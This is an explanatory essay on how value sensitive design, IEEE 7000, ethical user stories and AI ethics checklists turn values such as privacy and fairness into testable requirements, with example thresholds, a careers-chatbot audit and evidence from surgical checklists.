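Stakeholders often want incompatible things, and VSD has a structured way of choosing between design options, called "value dams and flows". The team first removes the dams, which are options that even a small percentage of stakeholders strongly object to. It then favours the flows, which are remaining options that a good percentage find appealing.

Suppose a company is planning an internal website where programmers share code and ask each other questions. The company asks 50 employees about three possible features.

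| Feature | Strongly object | Find it appealing |
|---|---|---|
| Show who has viewed each file | 15 (30%) | 10 (20%) |
| Let people ask questions anonymously | 4 (8%) | 35 (70%) |
| Show how often others reuse a person's code | 1 (2%) | 30 (60%) |

Friedman and colleagues report that researchers have used a cut-off of roughly 7–10% for dams, and they call the right figure an open research question. In this example, a 10% cut-off keeps anonymous questions, which become the most popular feature, while a 7% cut-off removes them. If one employee had held a milder opinion, the share strongly opposed would have fallen to 6%, and the feature would have stayed under either cut-off.

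A low cut-off protects minorities whom a majority vote would override. However, it counts serious and trivial objections equally, and the result depends on whom the team asked. Still, two people who apply the same cut-off to the same answers will make the same decision, and anyone who disagrees can challenge the number.

Dams also lead to testable requirements more directly than flows do, because a rejected option becomes a prohibition. "The site shall not show who has viewed a file" needs no threshold, and a tester can check it by logging in. One project on mobile phone safety for teenagers used the method to identify when an app should not collect certain data about them and pass it to their parents. Inspectors can check such a rule by recording what the phone sends. In another project, researchers showed heart patients mock-ups of security measures for their implanted devices, including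 a bracelet carrying a password and a tattoo visible only under ultraviolet light. The researchers then removed the measures that patients found objectionable.

Another VSD method can help a team set a limit. The team asks people the same question at several levels of detail, such as how comfortable they would be if anyone could search public records by state, city, postcode or home address. If most people are comfortable with postcodes and few with addresses, the team has a reason to allow searches by postcode but not by address, and a tester can check whether the search function respects that limit.

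### What published projects delivered

Few papers on VSD describe a complete project of this kind. In *Twenty years of value sensitive design*, Winkler and Spiekermann (2018) reviewed academic work from 1996 to 2016 and sorted the 219 papers they could access.

| What the paper did | Papers |
|---|---|
| Drew on related fields, without applying any of the three investigations | 106 |
| Worked only on what various values mean | 63 |
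| Contributed to an individual VSD technique | 22 |
| Proposed extensions to VSD | 11 |
| Developed a technology using all three investigations | 17 |

Seventeen of the 219 projects, about 8%, set out to develop something. This figure is not a success rate, because a paper that clarifies what trust means online or improves an interview technique has no system to test, and a later project may build on its work. The 17 development projects are the fairer group to examine.

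All 17 offered technical measures to address the values they had identified. Eleven did so by reviewing existing technology and matching known features to values, such as encryption to security. In most of these, the researchers relied on their own background knowledge to make the choice. The other six worked with stakeholders, held brainstorming sessions or used dams and flows.

A technical measure needs more detail before it becomes a testable requirement. If the designers of a photo-sharing app choose encryption to protect privacy, they still have to specify which data they will encrypt, who must be unable to read it and how to test this. Otherwise, they could encrypt each photo on its way to the server and then store it where any employee can open it. A testable requirement would be that an employee with full access to the storage server shall not be able to view users' photos, which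 a tester with the same access would check by trying to open 100 of them. The app might pass this test and still do nothing for people who appear in someone else's pictures without having agreed to it. Revealing this failure of validation takes a study of those people. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (2021), on algorithms that assign pupils to schools, likewise warns that a technology may support a value in theory without upholding it in use.

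Of the 17 projects, seven went straight from the conceptual investigation to the technical one and studied people afterwards, when they could learn whether the design suited anyone. Only four reported iterating between investigations, which Winkler and Spiekermann call alarming. Those four include two cases that people usually cite, the Mozilla browser and a large software organisation's internal website (the project that used dams and flows), so the usual examples are better than most. Other teams may have iterated without reporting it. The review did not record whether anyone tested a measure against an acceptance threshold, so it doesn't show how many projects produced a testable requirement.

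### Ethical theory and fixed steps

The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argued that VSD cannot distinguish "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes, and whims". On the code-sharing website, for instance, a manager who enjoys monitoring staff and a programmer who fears being monitored could both have strong objections, and the dams and flows method would count them equally. A survey of what people value cannot establish what they ought to value without a further argument, and philosophers call skipping that argument the naturalistic fallacy.

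Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018), in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, propose that VSD teams adopt an ethical theory and name it. They doubt that a very general principle, such as maximising utility, would determine what a team should do. They prefer a "mid-level" theory, which offers a small set of principles for a particular field. For example, medical ethics has a mid-level theory whose principles include respect for autonomy, and people who disagree about the foundations of morality can often accept that theory. The team then specifies each principle for its own project. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* describes an example for healthcare robots, in which Aimee van Wynsberghe built VSD around four elements of good care: attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness.

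Such a theory would support backward traceability by helping a team explain why it chose one value over another. It would help less with testing, because "respect autonomy" is no more testable than "protect privacy". Jacobs and Huldtgren also acknowledge the criticism that different people may rank and specify the same principles differently.

The second complaint is that nobody can repeat the procedure. Winkler and Spiekermann found that three of the 17 projects gave a specific or reproducible method for identifying stakeholders. Seven recognised that values might conflict, but the only structured and reproducible method for handling conflicts was value dams and flows. Winkler and Spiekermann could not tell how any of the projects had arrived at its definitions of values.

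Hendry, Friedman and Ballard (2021), in *Value sensitive design as a formative framework*, reply that VSD was never meant to be a fixed procedure. They cite the draft of what became the IEEE 7000 standard as an example of a prescriptive framework, which lays down steps. A formative framework such as VSD guides designers within limits but lets them choose the methods and their order. VSD requires a team to address the interests of indirect stakeholders, but the team may identify those people through interviews, a card exercise or some other method. Hendry and colleagues warn that overly specific instructions may lead designers to overlook what is unusual about a situation and produce designs that do more harm than good.

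This is a good answer to anyone who faults VSD for lacking a fixed sequence of steps, but a weaker one to Winkler and Spiekermann, because a team can choose its own methods and still write down what it did. It also fits poorly with what Friedman and colleagues had said four years earlier. They wanted human values to join reliability, efficiency and correctness as criteria by which people may judge a system poor and its designers negligent. Judging a system poor on privacy requires a criterion that it failed to meet. VSD allows a team to write one, and the Mozilla project came close, but the framework does not require it.

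### Applications to AI

Cociancig and Heuer (2026), in *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 37 studies that applied VSD to AI systems such as drones, chatbots and autonomous vehicles. Of these, 34 included a conceptual investigation and 21 carried out all three kinds of investigation. An earlier review by Gerdes and Frandsen (2023) had concluded that VSD research neglects technical investigations, but Cociancig and Heuer could not confirm this for AI. Their selection may partly explain this, because they excluded papers that applied no investigation. They also excluded studies that altered VSD, some of which may have added a stricter requirements step.

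Only one of the 37 studies reported iterating. That count may reflect a strict definition of iteration, because the review also mentions several teams that refined prototypes after feedback. Other teams collected feedback but left the redesign to a future project.

Most of the technical investigations tried to translate values into design requirements, but Cociancig and Heuer found this step the least explained. Few studies described a method for doing so, and one remarked that "usually more than one translation is possible". The more structured studies used a values hierarchy like the one for hens, tried out mock-ups, or compared their design with similar systems. One study noted that linking values to options in an algorithm is difficult and takes expertise that some stakeholders lack.

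Only one study in the review mentioned generative AI. Newer work has begun to fill that gap, often using VSD to decide what to ask people. *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (2026) used a stakeholder analysis to prepare for interviews. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) showed people 13 values from the VSD literature and asked which mattered most in system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot. A developer could use the answers to decide which requirement to write first, but not what it should specify.

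*Is It Possible to Make Chatbots Virtuous?* (2026) applies a related three-part method that starts from a chosen tradition of virtue ethics, much as VSD's critics recommend. It presents five design patterns for chatbots and reports interviews with researchers and industry practitioners about the advantages and drawbacks of each. The interviews provide useful early feedback, but they do not establish whether a chatbot built to one of the patterns would behave as intended.

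*Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) has a more practical aim. It used repeated VSD cycles to turn expectations about responsible AI into constraints that engineering teams can implement and audit. For example, claims in a model's documentation must rest on evidence that others can verify. An auditor can check whether they do, but as with other model card requirements, this tests only the document.

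*LLM Use for Mental Health* (2025) points out that developers can build a value into ordinary software deterministically, whereas a language model learns values from large datasets and represents them probabilistically. The browser plug-in should block a cookie every time if it is designed to block it, but a chatbot that is supposed to respect users' autonomy may do so in most conversations and lecture them in the rest. A requirement for the chatbot therefore needs a percentage, as the one for the hospital's search service did, and a valid way of scoring conversations, which the search service did not need.

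Published examples from inside companies are mostly older and do not involve AI. Public Sphere Project's *value sensitive design* lists a 1997 study on universal access within a communications company. The code-sharing example above is loosely based on the software organisation's 2007 project, which used dams and flows to help choose the website's features and the company's rules for using it. Friedman and colleagues created a set of 32 Envisioning Cards to bring VSD into industry. Each card presents a theme, such as indirect stakeholders, and a short design activity. Participants in one professional workshop used the cards to anticipate the benefits and harms of persuasion profiling. These examples show that parts of VSD can work in a company, but they are little evidence of how often companies use it.

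A company may also lack the power to build what its VSD team recommends. Jacobs, Kurtz and colleagues (2021), in *Value Sensitive Design and power in socio-technical ecosystems*, describe how Apple's decisions limit the makers of iPhone apps. Some apps had been using the network addresses of nearby equipment to work out users' locations without permission. Apple blocked access to those addresses in 2017, which protected privacy but also disabled legitimate apps that needed them to offer network services. The makers of those apps could no longer choose a privacy protection that kept their product working. Similarly, a team that builds a chatbot on another company's model can test the chatbot's answers against a requirement, but may be unable to change the model if the chatbot fails.

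## Methods that add a requirements step: IEEE 7000 and ethical user stories

Sarah Spiekermann and Till Winkler, whose review of VSD found few procedures that another team could repeat, helped write IEEE 7000, a standard that lays down fixed steps. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the working group and Winkler was a member. The engineering association IEEE published the standard in 2021 after five years of work, and the International Organization for Standardization adopted it in 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. Its supporters call the approach value-based engineering. It keeps much of VSD, including the attention to indirect stakeholders, but also requires teams to turn values into requirements and record how they did so.

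### From helpfulness to a help button

Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, illustrate the approach with an app that tracks customers' locations inside a fashion shop for older people. A team looks for values by asking stakeholders three questions, each based on a moral theory. What good and harm would the system do if a great many people used it? How would using it affect their character in the long run? Which personal principles does the team think society must preserve?

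The team is not supposed to start from a published list of values. In one exercise, students who had read such a list named privacy as the app's main ethical issue, while students who had not read it but had talked to customers in the shop named helpfulness. Only the second group had visited the shop, so the visit may explain the result better than the list does.

The standard then leads from the value to the software in four steps. The wording of the two requirements below is illustrative.

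| Step | Meaning | Shop app |
|---|---|---|
| Core value | A value that is central to this system | Helpfulness |
| Value quality | A concrete way in which the system can support or undermine the value | Customers reach an assistant quickly |
| Ethical value requirement (EVR) | A technical or organisational requirement that serves the value | Customers shall be able to summon an assistant easily, and the shop shall employ enough staff to respond |
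| System requirement | What the technology has to do | The app shall have a help button that sends the customer's location to the staff |

The team numbers each link and enters it in a document called the value register. A reviewer can then trace the button back to helpfulness, and the team can later record whether customers got help sooner. Few ordinary software projects keep such complete records.

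Before writing requirements, managers and stakeholder representatives rank the core values. They take laws and human rights agreements into account, so privacy may rank above helpfulness even if customers care more about helpfulness. For hard cases, the standard borrows a hierarchy from the philosopher Max Scheler, in which higher values last longer and depend less on other values. Fairness, for example, ranks above convenience. The hierarchy would not help the employer with the résumé screener, because the conflicting measures are both measures of fairness.

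A team can get from an EVR to system requirements by two risk-based routes. On the standard route, the team asks what could prevent the system from meeting the EVR and designs a control against each threat. In the shop, the assistant might be in the stockroom and miss the call. As a control, the app could pass an unanswered call to a second assistant after 30 seconds. A tester can check this by pressing the button and ignoring the first call.

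The other route is for cases where a system puts critical values such as health at risk or a regulator demands an impact assessment. Here the team also estimates how likely each threat is and how much damage it could do, chooses controls to match, and documents the remaining risk. If the button summoned first-aiders, the team might decide that 30 seconds was too long.

Asking about threats is a good way to reach something testable, because a tester can produce a missed call but can't test "helpful" directly. However, the controls cover only the threats that the team thought of.

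### What "comprehensible for laypeople" leaves open

Spiekermann and Winkler's example of an EVR is that users must be able to consent to data processing in an easy and informed way, where "informed" means that the information is "instantly accessible and comprehensible for laypeople". This is more specific than "respect privacy" and rules out a notice that only lawyers can follow. But it has no acceptance threshold. It does not specify which laypeople have to understand the notice, how many of them, or how to test whether they do.

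Spiekermann and Winkler recommend qualifying EVRs with adjectives of this kind "or even" with testable thresholds, which they say could later serve for certification. A team can therefore fill in the register without setting a threshold. The following testable version is an illustration and does not come from the standard:

> At least 80% of adult customers without training in law or computing shall understand what the consent screen asks them to accept. *Test: 200 such customers go through the normal sign-up process and then answer five multiple-choice questions with four options each. The questions cover what the app records, who receives the data, how long the company keeps it, how to withdraw consent and what happens after a refusal. A customer who gets at least four right counts as understanding. The screen passes if at least 170 customers do.*

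The pass mark is 170 rather than 160 because a sample can exceed the true rate by chance. If exactly 80% of all customers understood the screen, a sample of 200 would reach 170 less than 5% of the time. Someone who guessed every answer would have a less than 2% chance of getting four right.

The team still has to justify the 80% figure and the choice of questions. A customer might correctly answer that "partners" receive the data without realising that these include insurers, in which case the test would have poor content validity. The test also covers only comprehension, so "easy" needs its own requirement, for example that refusing takes no more taps than accepting.

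IEEE 7000 includes an airport body scanner example that comes closer to a testable requirement, which Winkler (2023) reproduces in *A Concept for Evaluating Value-oriented Frameworks in Software Engineering*. The core value is privacy, and the ethical value requirement (EVR) is that the system shall protect the privacy of passengers' body images. The system requirement is to display suspicious items on a generic body outline. Winkler considers this system requirement too broad because it does not specify, for example, how much metal counts as contraband.

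That is a fair criticism of the scanner's security function, but the privacy part is already testable. An inspector can scan ten volunteers and see whether the screen shows an outline or their bodies. The requirement works because the designers chose a feature that removes the problem, so nobody has to measure how much privacy is enough. It covers only the display, though, so a second requirement would have to prohibit the machine from storing the original images.

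### Many values, and an experiment on requirements

The standard's questions elicit many values. Spiekermann and Winkler report that stakeholders in three case studies each named an average of 16 to 19 values. For a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, students of innovation management listed 54 ways the platform could violate values and 63 values it could promote. Writing and testing even one requirement for each would be a large project, so which requirements get written depends largely on which values the managers rank highly.

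Bednar and Spiekermann (2023), in *The Power of Ethics*, compared the three moral questions with product roadmapping, a common way of planning features around technology trends, competitors and customers' needs. Seventy-one master's students in information systems worked on a bike courier app, a smart teddy bear or the telemedicine platform, the last mostly in pairs. They all made a roadmap first, then took a six-hour course on the ethical theories and analysed the same product again. The researchers counted only new ideas from the second task.

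| Average per participant or team | Roadmap | Added by the ethical analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas related to values | 5.4 | 17.8 |
| Possible adverse effects | 0 | 10.0 |
| Groups of stakeholders | 2.3 | 4.9 |

The ethical task asked for harms and the roadmap task did not, which makes the contrast in adverse effects less striking. The students also did the tasks in a fixed order, so they had had more time to think about the product by the second one, and Bednar and Spiekermann advise caution about the statistical comparison. Still, the students were free to mention harms in their roadmaps, and none did. A company that plans only with roadmaps could plausibly miss problems that a few hours of structured questions would reveal.

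The study measured ideas rather than requirements. The students proposed product characteristics to address the values, but nobody assessed whether an engineer could test those characteristics.

Winkler came closer to measuring requirements in an experiment with 293 people, again mostly students. They imagined that only one navigation app existed and wrote down what its developers should never forget. Different groups received definitions of goals, needs, human values, user requirements or "material values", Scheler's concept, which IEEE 7000 uses. Winkler and a second coder broke the answers down into system requirements.

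Answers about material values yielded an average of 2.2 functional requirements, which describe what a system does, such as showing the arrival time. Answers about goals yielded 3.4, and answers about user requirements yielded 3.6. The groups did not differ significantly in the number of non-functional requirements, such as how precise the time should be.

The participants spent about five minutes on the task and did not go through the standard's steps, so this tested only vocabulary. Still, the result suggests that asking people about values is not enough to produce requirements. If IEEE 7000 produces more requirements than VSD does, its later steps are the likely reason.

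### A careers chatbot with 32 kinds of fault

In early 2024, a large European public employment service launched a careers chatbot built on ChatGPT, and the public soon criticised it for false information and gender bias. Motnikar, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations*, used the value categories behind IEEE 7000 to find out what was going wrong. They began with 16,908 sessions from February and March 2024, many of them trivial, such as a request for a lasagne recipe. Filtering left 1,863 conversations, and from these they selected 187 in which users disclosed something sensitive, such as an illness or money problems. Those 187 contained 593 chatbot answers.

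The researchers identified nine core values and 32 kinds of "misalignment", or ways an answer undermined a value. Problems with attentivity, the chatbot's ability to keep track of a conversation, affected 25.8% of the answers. In one case the chatbot recommended teaching to someone who had just said they no longer wanted to teach. Problems with clarity were the rarest, at 6.1%. Other answers were condescending, or encouraged users to pursue unlikely careers without mentioning the risks.

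Motnikar and colleagues did not turn any of this into requirements. They wrote no EVRs and set no thresholds. They end with design suggestions, such as defining the level of formality more precisely in the chatbot's instructions and improving how it stores key information. The work also took place after the launch, when users had already received the bad advice.

A developer could nevertheless get from some of the 32 faults to a requirement quite quickly. For the teaching case, it might be:

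> The chatbot shall not recommend an occupation that the user has ruled out earlier in the conversation. *Test: run 300 scripted conversations in which the user rules out one occupation. The chatbot passes if it recommends that occupation in no more than three.*

Two testers could easily disagree about whether an answer was condescending, but rarely about whether the chatbot had recommended teaching. The researchers divided the conversations among the coders, settled doubtful cases by discussion and chose not to measure agreement, reasoning that judgements about values vary between people. That is a reasonable way to find faults, but an acceptance test needs a scoring rule that different people apply in much the same way.

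Motnikar and colleagues also argue that "gender bias" is too general a complaint, and they divide it into problems of prudence, helpfulness, courtesy and coherence. For example, the chatbot assumed that a user interested in nursing was a woman, a fault of prudence that a tester can look for. But classifying answers one at a time could miss a pattern across users. If the chatbot suggests nursing to most women and engineering to most men, each suggestion may look sensible. Finding the pattern requires a different test, in which users differ only in the gender they give.

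### Early users of the standard

In October 2024, the City of Vienna announced that it would use value-based engineering to improve its web portal, mein.wien, and that it aimed for at least one certification against IEEE 7000. Austrian Standards, the national standards body, had begun certifying individuals as value-based engineering "ambassadors" that July. Certifying a project would show more than certifying that someone knows the method, but IEEE 7000 describes a process, so a team could follow every step and still set a low threshold or none. According to Winkler, the standard includes a warning that it cannot guarantee an ethical system.

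The chief technology officer of UNICEF's Yoma platform, another early case, told Spiekermann that the approach would change 80–85% of how one designs a system, and that he would "definitely use it again". A change that large may deter a company that already has a product. The telemedicine start-up's managers were reluctant to change their plans because they had already settled on a business purpose.

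The start-up also depended on other companies for video calls and data storage. Spiekermann and Winkler (2020), in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, recommend choosing partners that give access to the relevant parts of their systems, but acknowledge that customers have little influence over standard cloud services.

Winkler also raises the concern that managers responsible for a project could withhold an awkward entry in the value register, because they must approve the information the project shares with stakeholders. Engineers would still have a traceable requirement, but the people it is supposed to protect might never see it.

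### Ethical user stories

Many software teams would find the standard's documents too burdensome. They practise agile development, building a product in short cycles and describing each piece of work in a "user story" that states who wants something, what they want and why. Each story has an acceptance criterion, a condition that must be met before the team counts the work as finished, so the format already has a place for a test.

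Researchers at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland, including Ville Vakkuri and Erika Halme, developed ethical user stories to use this format for AI ethics. They usually start from ECCOLA, a set of 21 cards in eight themes, such as data, fairness and accountability. A team picks the relevant cards for each cycle and discusses them. According to *ECCOLA* (2020), the paper that introduced the method, product owners, who decide what a team builds next, should end up with user stories. For a team of developers the aim is discussion, and for a developer working alone it is awareness. *A Deployment Model to Extend Ethically Aligned AI Implementation Method ECCOLA* (2021) reports that an initial validation found a positive effect on the attention developers and product managers paid to ethics.

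*Implementation of Ethically Aligned Design with Ethical User stories* (Halme, Agbese and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial of the method in a project to digitalise port terminals. Industrial and research partners discussed five cards in an online workshop on passenger traffic and wrote 193 notes. Researchers, most of them doctoral students, turned the usable notes into 125 stories.

In one story, a data analyst wants to know that purchased data are of good quality and unbiased, so that they can offer passengers a fair service. The acceptance criterion is "Documentation and logs of data sources for traceability are kept." A tester can confirm that the logs exist, but the data could be badly biased and still pass. Suppose the team used the data to train a camera system that counts the people in each car. A better criterion would be that the system misses no more than 2% of adults and no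 more than 2% of children in 1,000 cars whose occupants staff have also counted by hand.

Other stories from the project vary widely in how well their criteria work.

| Who wants what | Acceptance criterion | What a tester can check |
|---|---|---|
| A passenger wants to see and erase their data | The system can find and erase a person's data on request | Whether a search still finds the data after a request |
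| A driver wants port systems to leave the car's own systems alone | No port feature interferes with them "in an unwanted way" | Little, until someone lists the unwanted effects |
| A security officer wants AI to help track down a face | The surveillance system can search for a person from a photo | Whether the search finds the right person |

To be testable, the first criterion needs only a time limit and a rule about backup copies. The last is also testable, but it came from a discussion of "traceability", a card under the theme of transparency. Someone seems to have taken the word to mean tracing passengers. A team could build this feature, pass the test and have a record linking it to an ethics card, even though many passengers would regard face tracking as the ethical problem.

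In *Bringing Ethical Values into Agile Software Engineering*, Zimmermann, Stocker and Kapferer combine user stories with IEEE 7000. They add one line to the usual template for the values a feature promotes and another for the values it reduces. In the face-tracking story, the second line would presumably list privacy, and the team would have to accept that loss openly or drop the feature. The new lines improve the reasons behind a requirement but do not supply a test. Zimmermann and colleagues rely on ordinary acceptance testing for that.

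Ethical user stories can be traced to the reasons behind them and to later work, according to the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), but they are hard to scale to larger projects. Evidence from users is also thin. *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI-Based Systems* (2025) describes a newer deck of 26 cards for producing user stories. Forty computing students rated the deck as practical and good for raising awareness, but their ratings do not show whether the resulting stories had usable criteria.

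Fewer methods are available as a project approaches testing. *Operationalizing Human Values in Software Engineering* (2021) found 51 approaches for bringing values into software, of which 33 served requirements engineering. Far fewer served implementation and testing, and those had weaker validation in industry. The port project stopped at a similar point. One of the people who wrote its user stories felt that the process was unfinished because nobody had mentioned how to validate the stories.

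## Ethics checklists

A checklist takes a team less work than a value register or a set of user stories. The team downloads a list, works through it in a meeting or two, and continues development. How much the completed list can help an engineer depends on the wording of its items, which varies a good deal even within one document.

### Actions, properties and prompts

Checklist items come in three kinds. An action item records whether the team did something, such as train its staff. A property item records whether the system has a certain feature, such as an off switch. A prompt is a request for the team to think about something, such as who might lose out.

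Three well-known lists mix these kinds. *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) is by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission set up. The company DrivenData made Deon for data scientists and, in *An ethics checklist for data scientists*, describes its purpose as provoking conversations. Microsoft's list is the *AI Fairness Checklist* by Madaio et al. The table below gives eight items from these lists in shortened form.

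| Item | List | Kind | What a tester could check | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did you attack the system to find its weak points? | ALTAI | Action | Whether records of the exercise exist | Which attacks to try, and how many may succeed |
| Have we tested the results for fairness across affected groups? | Deon | Action | Whether test results exist | How large a difference is acceptable |
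| Define fairness criteria and acceptable deviations from them | Microsoft | Action | Whether the team wrote them down | The figures, which the team has to supply |
| Is there a "stop button" or a way to abort safely? | ALTAI | Property | Whether the button works | Who must be able to use it, how fast, and what "safely" means |
| Do you tell users that they are talking to an AI system? | ALTAI | Property | Whether the notice appears | When it must appear, and how many users must notice it |
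| Can we turn off the model or return to an earlier version? | Deon | Property | Whether the earlier version comes back | A time limit |
| Could users come to rely on the system too much? | ALTAI | Prompt | Nothing yet | A measure of over-reliance |
| Who will gain power from the system, and who will lose it? | Microsoft | Prompt | Nothing yet | A next step |

Property items come closest to testable requirements because a tester can examine the system itself. They mostly lack the details that turned "the system shall respond quickly" into a usable requirement for the hospital website. For the résumé screener, the stop button might become:

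> Any recruiter shall be able to stop the screener from its main menu. From one minute after the stop, the screener shall reject nobody, and all waiting applications shall go to a person. *Test: while the screener processes 500 applications, a recruiter with only the standard training stops it. Repeat with five recruiters and check the log each time.*

Action items are easy to verify, but verifying one shows what the team did rather than how the system behaves. Deon's fairness item, which NASA would call a personnel requirement, gives "disparate error rates" as its example in *Where things have gone wrong* on DrivenData's site. The screener's developers could measure a large gap between the groups, do nothing about it and still truthfully tick the box.

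Some actions do lead towards a requirement, however. In ALTAI's fairness section, the team has to say whether it considered other definitions, consulted affected communities about the right one and arranged to measure the one it chose. A team that did all three would have settled most of what "fair" left open for the screener, except the threshold. Another item concerns defining risk metrics and risk levels for each use, and in one the team has to give a figure for how long it will provide security updates.

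A team can develop a test from a checklist prompt, though the prompts themselves are not supposed to be testable. For example, if recruiters might rely on the screener too much, the developers could show them 50 recommendations, ten of them deliberately wrong, and require that they overturn at least eight of those ten.

ALTAI leaves such steps to the user. Its seven headings, such as "Societal and Environmental Well-being", are called requirements, but they are values in the sense engineers and philosophers of design use. According to the Insight Centre's *How to complete ALTAI*, the web version produces recommendations and a chart of how well the organisation believes its system adheres to the seven. The High-Level Expert Group on AI does not guarantee that a system assessed this way complies with them.

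### A checklist without thresholds

Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) decided against including acceptance thresholds in the Microsoft list. They describe its development in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*. They worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, who were working on 37 products, services or consulting projects. The researchers began with 14 interviews, then held 27 workshops in which participants suggested changes to a draft and marked the items they expected to find easy or difficult.

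Many participants said fairness work depended on luck, such as an engineer happening to spot a problem or two colleagues happening to sit near each other. They wanted a formal process because their companies dropped unofficial work first when time ran short. They also wanted the checklist to follow the stages of their projects, with examples of completed documents and room for each team to adapt it. The final version has six stages, from envisioning a product to monitoring it after launch, and suggests existing meetings where teams could discuss each one.

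Their main fear was that a list would make fairness look like something a team could guarantee by following a procedure. Some worried in particular about numerical targets. One product manager said that if an item asked "Have you met this number of things?", "it becomes easy to game". Madaio and colleagues therefore used words such as "scrutinize" and told teams to define their own fairness criteria.

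The same manager also complained that fairness work did not improve any of the company's main product metrics, which made the time spent on it hard to justify. Another participant wanted a vice-president to see a red, yellow or green rating for each product manager every quarter. So practitioners wanted metrics to help them get resources, but distrusted them as a standard to meet. Both views are reasonable, since a company that rewards green ratings will probably get them, whether or not its products become fairer.

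The checklist contains no thresholds, but a team can set its own. At the "Define" stage, the team chooses its criteria, how it will assess them and how much deviation it will accept. It then assesses the prototype and the finished system against these criteria, and monitors them after launch. A team that did this conscientiously would have a testable requirement before it had any results.

The list has two weak points here. If the system fails, the team should revise it, but if that "is not possible", the team may document why and only has to "consider" abandoning the product. The list also repeats acceptable deviation among the things to consider when assessing the results, so a team could relax its limit after seeing them. Recording the original limit with a date and a reason would at least make the change visible. One engineer in the study said, "I get paid to go fast", which suggests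 why a team might be tempted.

### The work of adapting a list

Four years later, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, studied what happens when teams adapt the checklist. They interviewed 13 practitioners from seven organisations for about an hour each. They asked them to alter the list for their own work while thinking aloud, and to sketch how the process would go. Three of the practitioners had already used this checklist and one had used Deon.

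Teams first had to decide which checklist items to keep or add. A healthcare team, for example, added concerns about confidential patient data. Then someone had to turn each item into tasks, assign them and fit them into the team's project software, which is often designed for tasks that people finish once. Prompts were particularly hard to act on. One participant loved the question about who gains and loses power but expected colleagues to reply, "Well, what do I do about that?"

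Participants mostly thought that product or project managers should adapt the list, but they did not know who should decide whether an item was complete. One wanted an adviser with enough training and authority to review a team's answers and say what the team had missed. Without someone in that role, nobody can accept or reject the evidence for an item, even if the item is well worded. Participants were equally unsure who could stop a release after a poor result in a fairness assessment.

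Adapting the list had benefits of its own. A data science manager described how an early discussion about whether to include race and gender in a model saved time later, because the team could refer back to what it had decided and why, which is an informal kind of traceability. Madaio and colleagues suggest that designers of such lists should leave some ambiguity, so that teams have to work out what fairness means for their product. This leaves the hardest part of writing a requirement to people who, by their own account, often lack the time or training for it. The study was small and relied partly on memory and on what people imagined they would do, so it cannot show how often teams succeed in defining fairness for their product.

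### What happened in surgery

Neither study measured whether the checklist made any product fairer. There is much better evidence on outcomes for surgical checklists. The World Health Organization's has 19 items, which staff go through before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. Most have plain answers, such as whether the patient received antibiotics within the past hour and whether the sponge count is correct. Others require the team to talk, with members introducing themselves by name and role and the surgeon describing any difficulties to expect.

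*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients who had operations before and after the researchers introduced a checklist at eight hospitals in eight cities, including Toronto, London, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. Ontario later required its hospitals to report publicly on their use of a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (David Urbach and colleagues, 2014) used health records to compare the three months before each hospital adopted one with the three months afterwards.

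| | Eight-hospital study | Ontario study |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Death rate before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complication rate before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

Deaths almost halved in the eight hospitals, but the fall in Ontario was small enough to be due to chance. The checklist may still have reduced the odds of death in Ontario by up to about a fifth, but the figures rule out an effect as large as the one in the earlier study.

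Lucian Leape, a specialist in patient safety, argued in an editorial published with the Ontario study that the most likely explanation was that staff had not really used the checklist. Ontario's hospitals reported very high compliance, but staff can complete a form without stopping to listen. The eight hospitals had volunteered for a research project, and local leaders introduced the checklist to their staff. Leape also thought that three months was too short for a surgical team to change how it works.

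Ontario also had less room to improve, since its death rate before the checklist was lower than the eight hospitals' rate afterwards. In the earlier study, the death rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0% at the four hospitals in poorer countries and from 0.9% to 0.6% at the four in richer countries, though the second drop could have been chance. The earlier study may also have overstated the effect, because it had no comparison group and people tend to take more care when researchers are watching.

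These explanations are compatible, and the data cannot separate them. A company that makes an ethics checklist compulsory and counts the completed forms is closer to the Ontario case than to the eight hospitals, which is a reason to expect modest results. An ethics checklist is also harder to make work, because surgeons repeat similar operations thousands of times and a hospital can count deaths within a month, whereas an AI team may launch a product once and never hear about the people it harmed.

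Madaio and colleagues think structural engineering is a closer comparison. Its checklists confirm that the right people have met and discussed the risks, many of which nobody can list in advance. There is little research on whether those checklists work.

### Box-ticking, and permission to speak

Ethics checklists are usually criticized for encouraging box-ticking, which sometimes means that people tick boxes without doing the work. After several airline crashes in the 1980s, researchers found that pilots had skipped or combined checklist items that seemed to repeat other checks. More specific wording can help, because it is harder to pretend that a model was restored to its earlier version in ten minutes than that a team "considered" something.

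Other critics object to the idea of ethics behind the lists, even when people fill them in honestly. In *The ethico-politics of design toolkits*, Hollanek (2024) draws on earlier reviews to argue that most AI ethics toolkits take a reductionist view of ethics, which limits the change they can bring about. Richmond Wong, Michael Madaio and Nick Merrill analysed 27 toolkits in *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2023) and found that they mostly supported technical work and gave little guidance on dealing with power inside an organisation, such as a manager who does not want to hear about a problem. Making the items more testable would not answer this objection and might strengthen it by drawing attention to whatever is easiest to test.

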